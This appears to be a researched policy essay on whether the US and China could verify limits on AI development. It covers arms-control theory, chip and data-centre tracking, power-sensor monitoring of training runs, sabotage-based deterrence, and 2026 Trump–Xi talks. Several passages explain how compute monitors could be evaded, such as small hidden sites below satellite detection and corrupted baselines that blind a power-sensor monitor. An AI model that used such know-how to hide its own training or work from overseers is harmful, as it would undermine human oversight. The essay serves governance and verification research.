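Private companies are also doing most of the AI development. President Roosevelt could have slowed the Manhattan Project with an order because it had a single owner, but American AI companies have competing owners and paying customers, and a slowdown affects many other businesses. Share prices fell on the Monday after Amodei's September essay, ABC News reports, partly because investors expected less demand for chips and data centres. So even if the government became convinced that China was not racing, American companies would still have strong reasons to race each other.

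Commercial use also makes a lead harder to keep. The United States never sold atomic bombs, but AI companies earn money by letting people use their models, and this access lets competitors copy them. If a company withholds its best model, it loses income that would fund the next one.

The biggest difference between the atomic bomb and AI is that the bomb project had a clear finish line, a successful test, which it reached in July 1945. Anthropic supports American leadership in AI but warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest over who has the best models, who uses them most widely at home and who sells them abroad. Bauschard adds that different countries could lead in different areas. For example, America might have the best model for mathematics while China had more AI in its factories.

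If AI takes over AI research, a company that reaches that stage a few months early could still improve faster than its rivals, and its lead could grow until nobody could catch up. This is the best reason to care about such a short lead, and it is also why the AI Futures Project wants to slow that stage down. But even the United States' four-year lead with the atomic bomb did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

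## Can rivals check each other without giving away their secrets?

Rivals have sometimes made enforceable agreements that restrain both sides, which the race objection assumes is impossible. Inspections have helped these agreements work, but inspectors may learn much more than whether a country is cheating. That risk was one of the reasons the 1946 talks on atomic weapons failed.

Governments could probably enforce a crude limit on the largest AI training runs now if they accepted very intrusive inspections. Most tools for checking subtler limits without exposing secrets are still designs or laboratory experiments.

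### When a deal is possible

Two states that arm against each other could both save money by agreeing not to, yet they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states often refuse to let a rival inspect them because the rival would learn things that would help it in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat, is incomplete because a state can prove it is not cheating by allowing inspections.

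In their model, one state could secretly build a weapon while another watches it. An agreement has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency:** monitoring must be good enough that cheating does not pay.
- **Security:** monitoring must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement.

A deal is possible if, and only if, some level of monitoring would deter cheating without revealing too much.

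Leaving out a small discount for future gains, the transparency requirement is

(s + (1 − s) × d) × R ≥ s × G − c

Here s is the chance that a period of secret work produces the weapon, and d is the chance that monitors detect the work if it has not yet succeeded. R is the most a cheat can lose when the deal collapses, G is the gain from having the weapon, and c is the cost of the secret work. Success also ends the deal, because the model assumes everyone then learns about the weapon.

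Suppose, using invented numbers, that R is 15, G is 60 and c is 1. If secret work has a 10% chance of success, monitors need at least a 26% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20%, they need at least a 67% chance. AI may be closer to the harder case if a hidden project could quickly turn a small lead into a large one.

If monitoring revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat. Even a state that could respond only slowly would be no worse off than without a deal. This assumes the state does respond when it catches its rival cheating.

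### Palaces, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure measures how large these arms races were, not how much of the arming the trade-off explains.

After the Gulf War, inspectors could not be sure that Iraq had given up its banned weapons without searching Saddam Hussein's palaces and questioning his Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams, and captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger that inspections posed. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it still had weapons. Coe and Vaynman find this danger a better explanation for the obstruction than the common view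 that Saddam kept his rivals guessing to deter Iran.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, so spies and newspapers could count them. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have exposed its weakness, and the minister in charge of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard".

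The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how negotiators can reduce the risk that inspections will expose secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles, which travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss. The Americans had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories either.

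The Americans later proposed inspections with access to a single missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles. American officials knew the Soviets could still hide some violations, but thought the check was good enough. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Routine inspections ended in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

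Better technology only partly explains the agreement. Soviet leaders had also come to think that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Who is in charge therefore partly determines how severe the trade-off looks. In a later book, described in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues that changes of leadership and social unrest can make arms control possible.

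### What inspectors could check in AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Anyone who owned more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent in other AI chips, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

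Enforcing such a treaty would involve several kinds of checks, and some would expose much more than others.

| What to check | Main methods | What a rival could learn | How ready the methods are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Tracking them from the factory | How many each country has and who owns them | Feasible for new chips, harder for existing ones |
| Data centres | Satellites, electricity records | Their size and location, which would also help an attacker | Good for large sites |
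| Training runs | Power sensors, devices that record data traffic, rerunning samples of work | Anything from the type of work to the code and data | Mostly designs and laboratory tests |
| Internal research | Resident auditors, code review, interviews, whistleblowers | Research plans and training methods | Interviews and whistleblowing could start soon |

New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) suggest that further work could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

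Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest detectable centre has about 10,000 H100 chips, but this figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones. The last column below assumes that each chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations per second.

| H100s in a hidden site | What it would look like from outside | Time to reach the draft treaty's limit |
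| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | A small building with unusually large cooling equipment | 3 days |
| 1,000 | A building with chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 1 month |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 10 months |
| 16 | A small group of computers | 5 years |

Satellites alone therefore could not enforce the treaty's limit. A site too small for them to spot reliably could exceed that limit within weeks. If the owners were hiding their work, even a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips might escape notice. The problem would also grow as methods improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year, which is one reason they want to restrict research as well as chips.

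Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one AI chip. A program learned the patterns of electric current the chip drew during permitted work, then flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day-long test, typically within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

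This result is encouraging because the sensor reveals much less than letting an inspector read the code would. But it comes from one chip and a small model. If every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre produced false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour. The method also needs a complete and genuine recording of permitted work to compare against. If the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor may miss training without any sign that it has failed.

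Other methods are less developed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that passes between a data centre and the outside world. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of hardware checks, found no prototype of a system that would require several parties to approve a training run cryptographically. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of AI verification. The institute wants the government and AI companies to build test sites where teams would try to cheat on mock agreements and catch each other cheating.

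Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend combining six largely independent kinds of check, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use separate devices attached to the chips. The other three, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, need little new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work against a government that chose loyal staff. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical checks until engineers make substantial progress.

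### Can anyone check research?

Internal research is the hardest thing to check. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would probably need a larger, more visible test before relying on a new method.

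Scher lists 28 ways rivals might check each other. Inspectors could work permanently inside AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Governments could pay whistleblowers and offer asylum to their families. The number of people to watch is manageable, perhaps tens of thousands, but watching them would be less useful if AI systems did most of the research, because copies of an AI system are easier to hide than scientists.

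Auditors who could recognise forbidden research would also see valuable permitted research. An AI system could inspect the company instead, report only whether it had complied, and then erase its own memory. The missile factory's sensor worked in much the same way, checking one thing and revealing little else. This arrangement would work only if both countries trusted the AI inspector, and each would worry that the other had tampered with it.

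The trade-off is worse for AI than for missiles in one respect, because someone who copies a trained model leaves with the finished product, which nobody can do by watching a missile factory. It may be milder in another, because many AI data centres belong to private companies, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspections of civilian sites to reveal fewer military secrets. That advantage will shrink if armed forces and intelligence agencies do more of their work in those data centres.

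Drastic limits may be easier to check than moderate ones. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off without reading any code. They need to know much more to confirm that a company is training models slowly, or using its chips to serve customers and not for research. The Institute for Progress warns that without better verification, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. For now, a government may find it harder to get a verifiable agreement on a modest slowdown than on a halt.

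### What sceptics say

In June 2026 Anthropic said that a coordinated slowdown would probably be good if companies and countries could verify it. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, agrees that the danger is serious but sees five obstacles. Anthropic had admitted the first four:

1. Earlier systems of verification took decades to build, and AI leaves much less time.
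2. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and cheating could bring a huge advantage.
3. Verification would have to cover every serious developer in the world.
4. It would need control over the supply of chips.
5. China is unlikely to cooperate.

Few of the tools exist, so the lack of time is a serious problem. Control of the chip supply looks more achievable because few companies make advanced chips. The comparison with silos is less convincing for the biggest projects, because a data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide. The INF Treaty also covered mobile missiles, which were hard to find.

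Goldstein thinks China has shown interest in safeguards mainly to blunt the American advantage. Chinese critics say much the same of American proposals, so each side's suspicion reinforces the other's. With good inspections, neither side would have to trust the other's motives, but both would still have to want an agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist. They also admit that the treaty they propose would give up the American lead and risk leaking sensitive information.

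Detecting violations may not be enough to deter them either. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States is usually reluctant to confront a country that breaks an arms control agreement, because it wants to protect the agreement. This challenges the assumption in Coe and Vaynman's model that detection leads to punishment. The draft treaty relies first on diplomacy and sanctions, then on stronger measures to disrupt forbidden projects. A country might risk cheating if it doubted that its rivals would use those measures.

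### Threatening sabotage instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of restraint that does not depend on a treaty. If one country seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might disrupt training with a secret cyberattack or, in the extreme, bomb the data centre. Since each country would expect this, none would try for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

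Deterrence by threat of sabotage works only if countries can see what their rivals are doing. A government cannot sabotage a project it does not know about, and a developer that expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear sabotage. Secrecy could also lead to attacks on harmless projects, because a frightened government might act on suspicion, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore call for transparency into data centres, although a rival could also use a list of data centres to choose targets.

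Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some value in deterrence, because mutual threats could slow both sides and so prevent a race. They doubt it would stop AI progress permanently, and they worry about escalation. If companies protected their systems well enough against cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which could start a war.

Hendrycks and colleagues have partial answers to this. They want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. But a government might still treat the bombing of its most valuable project as an act of war.

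Deciding when to act is also hard. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can recognise, but an AI project improves gradually and might have peaceful aims. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that technical work alone cannot solve open-ended problems such as setting thresholds for escalation and watching rival projects. Governments may also hesitate. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do it.

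Sabotage may be more useful as a last resort for enforcing an agreement than as a substitute for one. Inspectors could give governments better evidence before those governments made threats, and sanctions would give them something to try before sabotage. But a country would hesitate to admit inspectors if it thought their findings might guide an attack.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

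President Trump and President Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that when they met again in Washington on 25 September, the two sides agreed to continue a dialogue on AI and to discuss a way of notifying each other about incidents, but made no binding agreement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* goes further, reporting that they agreed to create such a channel.

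Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum safety guardrails, and that the United States had tightened its controls on advanced AI chips just before the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over those controls remained unresolved.

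The most specific claim came the next day, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is an American official's account of the talks. Neither government has explained how such an agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

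Neither a channel for reporting incidents nor a promise about military decisions limits how quickly either country can develop AI. The channel is easy to accept because each government decides what to report, so it gives away few secrets, but it also proves very little. A promise about military decisions would be hard to verify because an inspector would need to see how weapons and command systems work.

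These steps could still lead to stronger ones. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also begin with confidence-building measures and add limits and inspections later. The Institute for Progress wants American officials to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. The two governments could test a power sensor together on a few chips that held nothing secret, long before either had to decide whether to let inspectors into its best data centres.
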